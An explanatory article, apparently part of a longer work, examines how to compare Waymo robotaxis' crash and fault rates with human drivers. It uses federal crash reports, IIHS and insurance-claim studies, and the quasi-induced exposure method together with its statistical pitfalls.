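If a comparison ignores fault, nobody has to decide who caused each crash. Any researcher with the crash reports and mileage can repeat the count, and a company cannot improve its record by blaming the other driver. Shifting blame is a real risk when companies write the crash accounts themselves. Jang also used the language model to identify from these accounts which vehicle drove into the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had done so in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them.

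Counting every crash also includes those that an AI causes by braking for no reason, even if the driver behind is blamed. For anyone interested in the AI's effect on overall road safety, an injury matters just as much whoever was at fault.

The main objection to ignoring fault is that the AI's record depends on how other people drive. If drivers in one city use their phones more, robotaxis there will have more crashes even if they drive exactly as they do elsewhere. A local human benchmark corrects for much of this, because the same distracted drivers also hit human-driven cars. But crashes that neither the AI nor a human could have avoided still count in both crash rates. They move the ratio of the two rates closer to 1, which makes a very good AI look less good than it is.

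The opposite error is also possible. Suppose human drivers cause 2 crashes per million miles and are involved in 2 more that others cause. An AI that causes 2.5 and is involved in only 0.5 that others cause has 3 crashes to the humans' 4, a rate ratio of 0.75, so it looks 25% safer even though it causes 25% more crashes. Replacing a human driver with this AI still makes the streets safer, provided that the crashes it avoids don't happen to someone else instead. A city might reasonably accept that trade, but a person hit by the AI would have good reason to ask why it causes more crashes than a human driver. A low ratio is good evidence that replacing a human-driven mile with a robotaxi mile reduces crashes, but it doesn't show who causes the remaining ones.

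### A comparison without mileage

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, reached more mixed conclusions. They matched each of 548 crashes involving ADS cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same or a similar location, and controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. Compared with the human-driven crashes, the ADS crashes had 0.34 times the odds of having happened in rain and 0.17 times the odds of being broadside. But they had 5.25 times the odds of having happened at dawn or dusk, and about twice the odds of having happened while the car was turning.

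The authors interpret these ratios as the relative chances of crashing, and conclude that ADS cars are generally safer but more dangerous at dusk and when turning. The study cannot establish either conclusion, because it includes only crashes. Suppose an AI has 10 crashes over some distance, 2 of them at dusk, while human drivers have 40 over the same distance, 4 of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 2 to 8 for the AI and 4 to 36 for the humans, an odds ratio of 2.25. Yet the AI had half as many crashes at dusk as the humans did. The ratio is above 1 because the difference in other crashes was even larger, with 8 for the AI and 36 for the humans. The favourable results have the same problem, since an AI could have a low odds ratio for broadside crashes and still have a high rate of them per mile.

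The dawn and dusk result is also fragile. In the full data, which include Level 2 cars, 3.5% of automated crashes and 4.9% of human ones happened at dawn or dusk, so the fivefold difference appears only after matching and adjustment. Its confidence interval runs from about 2.6 to 10.8.

Jang also compares the mix of crashes, but makes no claim about rates. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path had a share among driverless crashes that was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share among human ones, depending on the definitions. This appears to contradict Abdel-Aty and Ding, but they grouped all turning together and did not limit their sample to driverless operation. Jang's result fits better with Waymo's, because a type of crash whose rate falls more than average also shrinks as a share of the total.

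### Limits of the results

Neither comparison has a useful result for deaths. Waymo includes fatal crashes in its serious-injury category, but says it has not driven far enough to compare them separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. At the human rate in their data, they would have expected only 1.1, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of having none. At the same rate, the expected number over 271 million miles is only about six.

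Both comparisons also exclude freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crash involvements in the IIHS data occurred. Waymo has begun driving on freeways but has too few miles there for a separate comparison. The driving differed on other roads too. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests Waymo's cars spent more of their time on slow streets, but no one has the mileage by speed limit to confirm it. On the other hand, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, which may mean robotaxis do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are generally higher.

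Neither study compares Waymo's cars with sober, attentive drivers alone. IIHS president David Harkey, in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and mentions that those drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive.

Both results depend directly on mileage that Waymo supplies, but Waymo would have had to overstate it about threefold to account for the whole difference in the IIHS study. The lack of usable mileage from other companies is a more serious problem. Teoh and colleagues identified 41 possibly police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars, compared with Waymo's 64, but could not calculate Cruise's crash rate. The results therefore apply only to Waymo's cars in the places where they have driven.

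## Who was at fault in crashes between driverless cars and people?

Waymo's cars crash far less often per mile than human drivers do, but that rate doesn't show who caused the crashes that remain. The federal reports don't identify who was at fault, and Waymo doesn't publish fault findings. Researchers, journalists and insurers have judged fault themselves, using different tests. Under every test, other people caused most of the crashes. The tests differ most on crashes in which a robotaxi stopped where nobody expected it to. Reviewers of Waymo's crashes also report this error more often than any other.

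### Police findings

For human drivers, the usual evidence of fault comes from the police. An officer who attends a crash may issue a citation (a ticket for breaking a traffic law) if there is enough evidence of a specific offence. Citations therefore don't cover crashes that no officer attends, or careless driving that breaks no particular rule. Some are also for offences that did not cause the crash, such as driving with an expired licence.

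On some crash forms, the officer also records what each driver did wrong, whether or not a ticket follows. Michigan's form has a "hazardous action" field for this, with entries such as failing to yield. The field covers many more crashes than citations do, because the officer can fill it in for every driver, including those who did nothing wrong. But the entry is one person's opinion, formed after the crash from the damage and the accounts of people who have reasons to blame each other.

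Both records suit an AI driver poorly. Traffic tickets were designed for human drivers, and an officer cannot interview software about a crash. The company's video could make the officer's finding more accurate than usual, but only if the company shares it. The standard lists of driver errors also have no obvious entry for braking for an emergency vehicle that may not be there, which Waymo's reports suggest has happened.

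### Who hit whom

Analysts can use the physical fact of which vehicle drove into the other instead of relying on the officer's opinion. They can apply the same test to AI and human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead in only 2 two-vehicle crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human-driven cars, although the confidence interval for the rate ratio (0.35 to 1.03) just includes no difference. Even if Waymo's cars do brake abruptly, they were not hit from behind more often than human-driven cars.

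The pattern goes back to the first years of testing. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* lists 14 crashes of Google's cars in automated mode between 2012 and 2016. In nine of them, someone ran into the back of a stationary Google car. Favarò and colleagues (2017), whose work Jang summarises, also found that most crashes in California's reports from September 2014 to March 2017 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit a test car that was stopped or barely moving. These cars had test drivers, so the early figures are weak evidence about driverless operation.

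The striking vehicle is not always the one that caused the crash. Teoh and colleagues examined 53 front-to-rear crashes, across all companies, that a person might have reported to the police. The AI's car was the striking vehicle in 3 of them, but the researchers judged that it was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 7. In 19 angle crashes, the AI's car was the striking vehicle in 6 and was, or may have been, the primary contributor in 3. Over all 159 possibly reportable crashes, the totals are 22 as striking vehicle and 23 as primary contributor, which are close only because such differences cancel out.

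Driving simulators turn geometry into verdicts. They produce too many collisions for people to judge, so they apply fixed rules. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, follow the rules of nuPlan, an established benchmark for driving software:

- A stationary car is never at fault.
- A car that drives into a stationary vehicle, or closes in on one ahead, is at fault.
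- A car in a side-on collision, or one hit from behind, is at fault only if it was changing lanes.
- A car that touches a pedestrian or cyclist is always at fault.

The rules are quick to apply and consistent, but they can assign fault to the wrong party. Suppose an AI runs a red light and a crossing car hits its side. The rules assign the AI no fault because it was not changing lanes. If instead the crossing car runs the light and ends up directly in front of the AI, the rules assign fault to the AI. They also assign no fault to an AI that stops abruptly for no reason and is hit from behind.

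Two of the rules conflict when applied to a real crash in Palo Alto in December 2025. A Waymo turning right stopped in a crosswalk, and a cyclist who had entered against a red light rode into its side. Under the first rule, the Waymo was not at fault because it was stationary, but under the last it was, because it touched a cyclist. Blaming the car for every such contact makes sense as a way to encourage cautious software, but it doesn't establish who drove badly.

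### Reading the crash reports

Someone who reads the account of a crash can consider details that its geometry doesn't show, such as why a car stopped. Teoh and colleagues read the account of every crash in their sample. Of Waymo's 64 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to the police, they judged the AI's car the primary contributor in 5 and possibly in 5 more. Of Cruise's 41, they judged it the primary contributor in 6 and possibly in 3 more.

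The AI was at least possibly the main cause in 16% of Waymo's crashes and 22% of Cruise's. There were too few crashes to conclude that Cruise's cars drove worse, and these percentages are shares of crashes, not rates per mile.

The AI's share was higher in crashes with people outside cars. Across all companies, including cars with test drivers, it was at least possibly the main contributor in 6 of 20 crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders or motorcyclists, compared with 17 of the other 139. These people are the most likely to be hurt by a mistake, but 20 crashes are too few for a firm conclusion.

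A mistake counts only if it was the "primary contributor" to the crash. If a robotaxi brakes too hard and the driver behind is looking at a phone, a reader who has to pick the main cause will probably pick the phone, and the hard braking won't be counted. The paper gives no written criteria for the choice, so another team might classify the same crashes differently.

Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviews 45 Waymo crashes from mid-February to mid-August 2025 that involved an injury or an airbag deployment, and explains its reasoning case by case. Somebody made a driving error in 41 of them, and the journalists attribute 37 of those mostly or wholly to other people. Three of the remaining four were sideswipes. In one, a Waymo trying to change lanes was blocked by a stopped car and halted partly across two lanes, and a driver behind scraped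 it while passing. In the fourth crash, a Waymo braked for a cat, and several cars behind ran into it and each other.

The other four of the 45 crashes involved no driving error, and they show that a crash can be Waymo's fault without being the AI's. In one, a front wheel came off. The review calls this arguably the crash most clearly Waymo's fault, but the wheel failure isn't evidence of how well the software drives. In the other three, a passenger opened a door into a passing cyclist or scooter rider. Two of these three were among the seven crashes with significant injuries. One injured cyclist sued, alleging that the car was illegally parked and gave its passengers no warning, which Waymo denied. If the car stopped where it shouldn't have, the AI's driving contributed to that crash.

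The second review, by Understanding AI, covers 78 crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, someone ran into the back of a Waymo, and in 24 of those the Waymo was at a stop sign or traffic light. In 24 other crashes, someone hit a Waymo from another direction or drove into its path. Two involved no contact with the Waymo. The review calls fault "mixed or unclear" in the other four: the Palo Alto crash; a rear-end collision after a Waymo braked for a dog; one in which a teenager got out of a moving car and had his foot run over; and one in which a child was hit near a school in Santa Monica.

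There were more than four crashes in which the AI may have made a mistake. The review describes others that it sorted into different groups, including the one in which a pickup fell from the freeway after a Waymo stopped in a lane, two rear-end crashes after braking that may have been needless, and at least one crash in which a Waymo was standing in a no-stopping zone. Adding these gives about eight of 78, or 10%, which is in line with the 8% to 16% in the IIHS study.

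Fault in some of these cases depends on the standard as much as on the facts. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith gave Understanding AI two tests for judging a stop in the no-stopping zone: whether it was lawful, and whether a taxi would have stopped there. A robotaxi could easily fail the first test and pass the second.

### An illustrative at-fault rate

Teoh and colleagues judged who contributed to Waymo's crashes but not who caused the human drivers' crashes, so comparing at-fault rates requires an assumption. The illustrative calculation below, which is not from their study, assumes that exactly one driver was at fault in every crash between human drivers.

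Human drivers had 0.54 involvements per million miles in single-vehicle crashes, 2.82 in two-vehicle crashes and 0.63 in crashes with three or more vehicles. Each two-vehicle crash adds two involvements but only one at-fault driver, so the second figure has to be halved. The third has to be divided by about three:

0.54 + 2.82/2 + 0.63/3 ≈ 2.2 at-fault drivers per million miles

Waymo's 5 to 10 at-fault crashes over 50 million miles come to 0.10 to 0.20 per million miles. The AI would therefore cause about 91% to 95% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers (a rate ratio of about 0.05 to 0.09), while being involved in 68% fewer (a rate ratio of 0.32). The two reductions differ because the AI was judged responsible for at most 16% of its crashes, while human drivers are assumed to be responsible for about 54% of theirs.

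On the same assumption, human drivers were involved in about 1.8 crashes caused by someone else per million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in 1.1 to 1.2, or 35% to 41% fewer. The AI may avoid some crashes that other people would have caused, or its cars may drive at times and in places where other people cause fewer.

The assumption about human drivers is crude, because some single-vehicle crashes involve a pedestrian or cyclist who was at fault. But even clearing the driver in every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist would lower the human rate only to about 2.0 and raise the upper ratio to 0.10. Chance adds more uncertainty, because the AI's rate is based on only 10 at-fault crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.04 to 0.17.

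### Who wrote the accounts

The companies write the narratives, which is the larger worry. Jang's language model was instructed to use contact geometry alone and ignore blame, but it identified the AI's car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of 26 crashes. The share of crashes with the AI as the striking vehicle fell from 10.7% in the contact data to 4.1% in the model's coding. In a larger set of reports, the model's coding matched the contact data 87% of the time. If the AI is the striking vehicle in only about a tenth of crashes, coding its car as struck every time would match about as often.

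Human readers may be harder to mislead than the model. Teoh and colleagues worked from narratives and found that the Waymo car was the striking vehicle in 11 of 64 crashes, or 17%. Their sample differs from Jang's, but nothing in the figure suggests that they missed striking vehicles as the model did. Contact data can confirm who hit whom, but not whether a robotaxi had a good reason to brake. For that, an outside reader usually has only the company's account.

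The following table shows how the illustrative ratio changes as more of Waymo's 64 crashes are blamed on the AI.

| Crashes blamed on the AI | Number | Per million miles | Ratio to human at-fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary contributor | 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Primary or possible contributor | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| The same 10, plus all 13 two-vehicle crashes in which someone hit it from behind | 23 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
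| 10 scaled up as if readers had missed as many cases as the language model did | 37 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Every crash | 64 | 1.28 | 0.59 |

The third row probably overstates the AI's share, even if the AI was to blame whenever someone hit it from behind, because some of the 13 crashes may already be among the 10. The last row shows that Waymo's cars would have needed about 108 at-fault crashes to match the human rate, but they had only 64 possibly reportable crashes of any kind. Bias in the narratives could greatly change the size of the AI's advantage, but it could not reverse it by shifting blame unless many crashes were also wrongly excluded from the count.

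### Liability claims as a test of fault

Insurance claims offer a test of fault that does not depend on the federal narratives. When a driver injures someone or damages their car, that person can claim against the driver's liability insurance, and the insurer decides whether its customer was responsible. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) therefore describes such claims as "a proxy for at-fault collisions". Unlike the illustration above, this test applies to both driverless cars and human drivers, because insurers assess claims against both.

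Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023) explain in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving* how actuaries can model liability decisions for robotaxi collisions. They assume that an insurer would judge an AI much as it judges a person, by asking who broke the rules of the road and who failed to drive prudently. In their simplified model, the robotaxi bears 0%, 50% or 100% of the liability for each collision, and any share above zero produces a claim.

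A claim count therefore measures how often a party bears some blame, not how much. Suppose a fleet has ten collisions and is fully liable for one, half liable for two and not liable for seven. It has three claims, but its average share of the blame is 20%. In this respect, a claim count is stricter on the AI than the IIHS coding, which records only the primary contributor.

Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, have published two comparisons. The first, which Waymo (2023) announced, covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* reports 0.78 property damage claims per million miles for Waymo, 76% fewer than the 3.26 for human drivers. Waymo had no bodily injury claims. The sample was very small, since Waymo's rate works out to only about three property damage claims over the 3.8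 million miles.

The second study, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer per mile than human drivers, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer. Those reductions imply that human drivers would have had about 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. Because Waymo had only two injury claims, the reduction in injury claims could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 70% to 99%.

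This study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, which are more likely to have features such as automatic emergency braking. Waymo's reductions were almost as large, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. Old cars without modern safety equipment therefore explain little of the AI's advantage.

The human benchmark has weaknesses. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* points out that the first study relied on estimates of how far insured people drove each year. That study also matched human drivers to Waymo's service area by ZIP code, but people who live in an area do much of their driving elsewhere, including on freeways that Waymo's driverless cars did not then use.

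How companies and insurers settle claims also affects the count. An insurer may pay a small, doubtful claim because contesting it would cost more, which adds a claim without showing fault. A company can lower its count by paying for a scratched bumper directly, and people do the same to keep their premiums down. Waymo's cars record their crashes in detail, so the company can disprove false accusations that a human driver might be unable to disprove. This would lower its claim rate even if its cars drove no more safely than people. But someone with a weak case may be more willing to pursue a large company than a private driver. People can also file injury claims long after a crash, so a fleet's most recent miles may look safer than they were.

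Claims should also exceed the number of serious at-fault crashes, because people claim for minor damage that they would never report to the police. Consistent with this, Waymo's nine property damage claims come to 0.36 per million miles, compared with 0.10 to 0.20 for the crashes that IIHS judged both possibly reportable and at least possibly the AI's fault. Most crashes in the federal data probably lead to no liability claim. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) counts 648 reported Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, or 5.6 per million miles. That is about 16 times the earlier rate of property damage claims.

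Together, the claims studies are the best evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer crashes than human drivers do, and are not just involved in fewer. Their reductions of 88% and 92% are close to the 91% to 95% in the illustration, although the two methods use different records and definitions of fault. The two methods are not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage for both and helped write the claims studies.

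The claims evidence is also out of date. In September 2026, Waymo still cited the 25.3-million-mile study as its latest, although its cars had by then driven more than ten times as far. Waymo offers the claims results as a partial answer when people ask why it does not publish fault information. At the earlier rates, 271 million miles would have produced about 96 property damage claims and 21 bodily injury claims. That would be enough to estimate the reductions much more precisely and to check whether they held as the service expanded.

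## How does quasi-induced exposure estimate risk without mileage?

Comparing crash rates per mile requires mileage records, which is why Teoh and colleagues could not give a crash rate for Cruise. Researchers who compare groups of human drivers have the same problem. An odometer doesn't record who was driving or at what hour, so its readings can't be used to work out how many miles drivers under 25 cover at night. Quasi-induced exposure instead estimates each group's share of the driving from crash reports alone.

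The method uses the innocent drivers in crashes to estimate how much of the driving each group does. A careless driver usually hits whoever is nearby, so the innocent driver is close to a random draw from the traffic at that place and time. *Sex Differences in the Amount and Patterns of Car-Driving Exposure in Spain* says such drivers had the "misfortune" to be in the wrong place at the wrong time. If 20% of the innocent drivers in night-time crashes are under 25, then drivers under 25 probably did about 20% of the night-time driving.

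### From single-vehicle crashes to findings of fault

The idea goes back to Thorpe, who in 1964 tried to work out exposure without any finding of fault. Thorpe assumed that every collision has one responsible and one innocent driver, and that a group's share of the responsible drivers equals its share of single-vehicle crashes. Call that share S, and call the group's share of all drivers in collisions T. Half the drivers in collisions are responsible and half are innocent, so T is the average of S and the group's exposure, E. Rearranging gives:

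E = 2T − S

This formula can produce a negative exposure, as Jiang (2005) explains in *An Investigation of the Underlying Assumptions of Quasi-Induced Exposure*. If a group had 12% of single-vehicle crashes and made up 5% of the drivers in collisions, its estimated share of the driving would be −2%. Young drunk drivers could produce figures like these, because they tend to drive late at night, when there are few other cars to hit.

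Carr (1969) used accident reports from Ontario to determine who was responsible for each crash, instead of inferring responsibility from single-vehicle crashes. Cerrelli (1973) did the same with crashes from 24 American states. The Federal Highway Administration's manual for researchers, *Indirect Methods to Account for Exposure in Highway Safety Studies* (1996), summarises both studies. Haight coined the name "quasi-induced exposure" for methods that need a judgement of fault as well as a count of crashes.

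Researchers made little practical use of the method until the late 1980s and 1990s. In 1997, Stamatiadis and Deacon used Kentucky crashes to show why Thorpe's shortcut should be abandoned. Drivers under 25 had a share of single-vehicle crashes (S) that was 1.21 times their share of multi-vehicle crashes (T), but for drivers over 75 the ratio was 0.31. At that ratio, Thorpe's formula gives the oldest drivers an exposure of 1.69T. Their share of responsible drivers divided by their estimated share of the driving would then be 0.18, which would make them look far safer than average.

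### The calculation

The modern procedure has three steps:

1. Keep only crashes between two vehicles in which exactly one driver was responsible. Researchers call these "clean" crashes.
2. List the at-fault drivers (D1) and the not-at-fault drivers (D2) separately.
3. Divide a group's share of D1 by its share of D2.

The result is the relative crash involvement ratio (IR):

IR = (D1 of group / all D1) / (D2 of group / all D2)

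Suppose young drivers are 30% of the at-fault drivers and 20% of the not-at-fault drivers. Their ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, so they cause 50% more crashes than their estimated share of the driving would predict.

The ratio of 1.5 compares young drivers with the average of all drivers, including themselves. The ratio for everyone else is 0.70/0.80, or 0.875. Dividing 1.5 by 0.875 gives 1.71, so young drivers cause 71% more crashes than other drivers for the same amount of driving.

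The Federal Highway Administration manual gives an example using 3,987 night-time crashes on Michigan interstates in 1988. Men were 78.4% of the at-fault drivers and 71.2% of the innocent ones, a ratio of 1.10. The ratio for women was 0.75. Dividing the first ratio by the second shows, without mileage data, that men caused about 47% more crashes than women for the same exposure.

### When the ratio equals relative risk per mile

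Suppose a group drives M miles. For each mile, it causes a crashes and is the innocent party in h crashes. It then adds aM drivers to D1 and hM drivers to D2. Every clean crash has one driver of each kind, so the two totals are equal and cancel out:

IR = aM / hM = a / h

The mileage also cancels, so the method doesn't need it. But h, the rate at which other drivers hit members of the group, remains.

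If h is the same for every group, it equals the average rate of innocent involvement. That equals the average rate of causing crashes, because each clean crash has one at-fault driver and one innocent driver. The ratio is then the group's rate of causing crashes per mile divided by the average rate, which is the relative risk researchers want.

If careless drivers hit some groups more often per mile than others, the ratio is wrong by the same factor. A group that causes crashes at the average rate but is hit half as often per mile as average would have a ratio of 2, so it would look twice as dangerous as average. Researchers therefore have to show that careless drivers hit each group in proportion to the miles it drives.

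### Checking for random selection

The simplest check needs only the crash data. If at-fault drivers hit others at random, the mix of innocent drivers should not depend on who hit them. Davis and Gao, in *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data*, test this by cross-tabulating the two drivers in each crash. On the Michigan interstates, 71.4% of the drivers hit by men were men, compared with 70.3% of those hit by women, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

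Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient. If men were twice as likely as women to be hit per mile driven, the data would still pass as long as that ratio was the same for male and female at-fault drivers.

Comparing innocent drivers with actual traffic is a stronger test. Lighthizer (1989), in *Empirical validation of quasi-induced exposure*, compared the innocent drivers in crashes on Interstate 94 in Michigan with drivers seen on the road. The two groups had similar shares of men and women, but their mixes of vehicle types matched less closely. Jiang objects that traffic at the observation sites may have differed from traffic where and when the crashes happened.

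Kirk and Stamatiadis (2001) used trip diaries from Fayette County, Kentucky, to estimate mileage by age, and compared the results with exposure estimated from crash data. For drivers aged 35 to 64, most pairs of estimates were within 4 percentage points of each other, although a few differed by as much as 15. For the oldest group, the diary estimate was two to three times the crash-based one. If the diaries were right, quasi-induced exposure would overstate that group's risk two- to threefold.

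Jiang also examined a case in which exposure was known to have changed. In April 1997, Michigan began barring most newly licensed teenagers from driving alone between midnight and 5 a.m. 16-year-olds averaged about 1.9% of the not-at-fault drivers in those hours in the three years Jiang examined before the change and about 0.85% in the three years after it, so the method's measure of exposure reflected the fall in their driving.

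Jiang's counts also show how the method separates how much people drive from how dangerously they drive. In those hours, the number of 16-year-olds at fault fell 59%, from 370 to 152, and the number not at fault fell from 209 to 75. The ratio of at-fault to not-at-fault drivers was 1.8 before the change and 2.0 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 16-year-olds caused fewer night-time crashes mainly because they drove less at night, and there is no sign that those still on the road drove more safely.

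The results were less clear for the neighbouring hours. Jiang expected some of the banned trips to move to the three hours before midnight, but the teenagers' share of innocent drivers generally fell in those hours too. It rose in the three hours after 5 a.m.

### Two-vehicle and three-vehicle crashes

Most researchers lack good mileage data, so they often compare the innocent drivers in two-vehicle crashes with those in crashes involving three or more vehicles. They reason that innocent drivers in the larger crashes are even more likely to be there by chance. If the two groups look alike, the two-vehicle group is probably representative too.

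Wang, Foss and Goodwin (2022), in *Unlicensed driving among young drivers in North Carolina*, used this check before estimating how much never-licensed teenagers drove. They compared innocent 16- and 17-year-old drivers in 90,467 two-vehicle crashes with those in 9,295 three-vehicle crashes. In both groups, 48% were male. In the two-vehicle crashes, 43% were aged 16 and 15% were Black, compared with 42% and 12% in the three-vehicle crashes.

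The study describes the groups as highly similar and treats the innocent drivers as representative of all driving at those ages. On that basis, unlicensed teenagers did 1.2% of the driving by 16-year-olds and 1.7% by 17-year-olds. In an earlier national survey, 4% of students in grades 9 to 11 said they drove without a licence for at least an hour a week. The survey figure is not directly comparable because it is a share of students, not of driving.

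A difference of three percentage points matters little for that purpose, but it could change a risk ratio substantially. The Black share of innocent drivers was about a fifth higher in the two-vehicle crashes than in the three-vehicle crashes. Any crash ratio for Black teenagers would therefore change by about a fifth depending on which set is used to estimate exposure.

Jiang ran the same kind of comparison in California, Maine, Michigan and Utah and treated differences of up to 4 percentage points as unimportant in practice. Nearly all the differences were within that margin, though many were statistically significant. But a fixed margin in percentage points is a very weak test for a small group. California drivers aged 80 and over made up 0.7% of the innocent drivers in two-vehicle crashes and 0.5% in crashes with more vehicles, a difference well within the margin. They made up 1.3% of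 the at-fault drivers in two-vehicle crashes, so the ratio of their at-fault share to their innocent share is about 1.8 with the first estimate of exposure and 2.6 with the second.

The two kinds of crash can also share a bias. If a group's members are good at avoiding crashes that other drivers would cause, they will be underrepresented among the innocent drivers in both.

### Different errors hit different drivers

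Zhang, Cai and Li (2023), in *The difference in quasi-induced exposure to crashes involving various hazardous driving actions*, found a more serious problem. They divided 114,666 clean crashes in Michigan in 2014 by the at-fault driver's error. If the innocent drivers were a random sample of all Michigan traffic, their mix of ages, sexes and vehicle types should have been the same for every error, but all three differed. The table shows four of the errors, with shares calculated from the paper's counts.

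| At-fault driver's error | Drivers aged 15–30 among the innocent | Heavy vehicles among the innocent | IR, drivers aged 15–30 | IR, heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving too fast | 24% | 12.3% | 2.11 | 0.26 |
| Failing to yield | 33% | 4.1% | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| Failing to stop in the clear distance ahead | 25% | 3.9% | 1.84 | 0.75 |
| Improper backing | 27% | 3.6% | 1.07 | 3.91 |

The threefold difference in the share of heavy vehicles is not trivial, although with so many crashes even trivial differences would be statistically significant. The paper offers two explanations. Speeding crashes tend to happen on fast roads, where trucks do much of their driving, and a speeding car is more likely to run into a truck because the difference in speed is greater.

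If trucks really are 12% of the traffic where people speed, the innocent drivers are a fair sample of that traffic, and 0.26 is a fair ratio for trucks. If trucks are only easier for a speeding car to hit, their estimated exposure is too high and their ratio too low. Using their share of innocent drivers across all the crashes, 5.2%, would raise their ratio for speeding to about 0.6. The study had no mileage data to test which explanation is right.

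In either case, the estimate of exposure depends on which errors the police record. If a state's police record speeding well but often miss failures to yield, the state will appear to have more trucks and fewer young drivers on its roads than it really has. A single ratio for all crashes also hides large differences in behaviour. Heavy vehicles cause far more than their share of backing crashes but far less than their share of speeding crashes.

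### Errors in deciding who was responsible

Researchers long relied on police citations, usually, to decide who was at fault. An officer who learns that a driver has been drinking or has a suspended licence may be more likely to blame that driver, regardless of what happened on the road. DeYoung and colleagues called this a "negative halo effect" in 1997. Officers also rarely cite a driver who has died, which makes groups whose drivers often die in crashes look safer than they are.

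A mistake about fault affects the ratio twice, because it adds a driver to D1 and removes one from D2. In the earlier example, 30 young drivers were at fault and 20 were not at fault in every 100 crashes. If an officer blames a young driver for an older driver's error in 2 of those crashes, the counts become 32 and 18. Errors in 2% of crashes therefore raise the ratio by 19%, from 1.5 to 1.78.

Many researchers now instead use the driver errors that officers record on the crash form. Wang and colleagues did this and checked for racial bias. Officers recorded no contributing action for 32.1% of White and 31.8% of Black teenage drivers in crashes. This similarity is reassuring, but it would rule out bias only if the two groups were in fact blameless equally often.

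In the Michigan data, about 4% of the information on drivers' actions is missing, and officers put another 5% under "other" because they could not tell what had happened. Jiang also points out that the same officer records the action and decides on the citation, so a prejudice can affect both.

Some crash databases don't record who was responsible. In *Driver Liability Assessment in Vehicle Collisions in Spain*, Sanjurjo-de-No, Arenas-Ramírez and colleagues (2021) inferred responsibility for 145,904 drivers by using a clustering program to group those with similar offences and conditions, then judging how likely each cluster was to be at fault. They found that alcohol or drug use could influence this judgment, and researchers have long disputed whether it should. A drunk driver is more likely to have caused a crash, but a researcher who counts drunkenness as fault can no longer use the results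 to measure how dangerous drunk drivers are.

### Crashes that drop out

The method also discards every crash in which both drivers did something wrong. In the earlier plastic-bag crash, neither driver is clearly innocent, so neither can be used to measure exposure. Jiang gives the example of two aggressive young drivers who chase each other along a freeway and sideswipe. Leaving out such crashes keeps drivers who were partly at fault out of the innocent sample, but it makes a group look safer than it is if its members often crash this way.

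Single-vehicle crashes are also excluded because they have no innocent driver, which leaves out many at-fault drivers. In *Explaining the Association between Driver's Age and the Risk*, Gomes-Franco, Rivera-Izquierdo and colleagues (2020) added 31,290 drivers from single-vehicle crashes in Spain to 50,781 at-fault drivers from collisions, so single-vehicle crashes supplied 38% of the at-fault group. The comparison group was 52,131 innocent drivers from the same collisions.

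Compared with drivers aged 35 to 44, the odds of being in the at-fault group were 2.14 times as high for drivers aged 18 to 24 and 3.30 times as high for those over 74. The paper attributes about nine-tenths of each increase to the drivers themselves and the rest to their vehicles and the conditions they drove in.

When single-vehicle crashes are added, the exposure estimate still comes from innocent drivers in collisions, so Thorpe's negative exposures don't return. But this requires assuming that those drivers represent the traffic where single-vehicle crashes happen. On an empty rural road at 3 a.m., many drivers may run off the road when there are almost no other vehicles to hit. Gomes-Franco and colleagues adjust for the hour, road type and traffic density, which should reduce this problem but not remove it.

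### Skill at avoiding other people's mistakes

The method has a deeper problem that would remain even if fault were always assigned correctly. Good drivers cause fewer crashes and also avoid some that others would have caused, by leaving room or noticing that someone is about to run a light. They therefore appear less often among the innocent drivers in crashes, so the method underestimates how much they drive. This makes the reasoning circular, because the measure of exposure already reflects part of the safety it is supposed to help measure.

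Suppose a small group of drivers causes crashes at half the average rate per mile and also avoids half of the crashes that others would have caused. Both a and h are half the average, so the ratio is 1, the same as for average drivers, even though the group is twice as safe in both respects. A group that causes crashes at the average rate but reacts slowly to other people's errors would get a ratio below 1 and look safer than it is.

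Differences in speed can have a similar effect. Jiang notes that cars on freeways overtake trucks more often than trucks overtake cars. Cars therefore have more chances to hit trucks than trucks have to hit cars, even if their drivers are equally careful. In Michigan crashes from 2001, the ratio for slow-moving vehicles, mostly heavy trucks, fell from 1.17 on roads with limits below 40 mph to 0.82 on roads with limits above 55 mph. Trucks also make up more of the traffic on faster roads, which may explain part of that fall.

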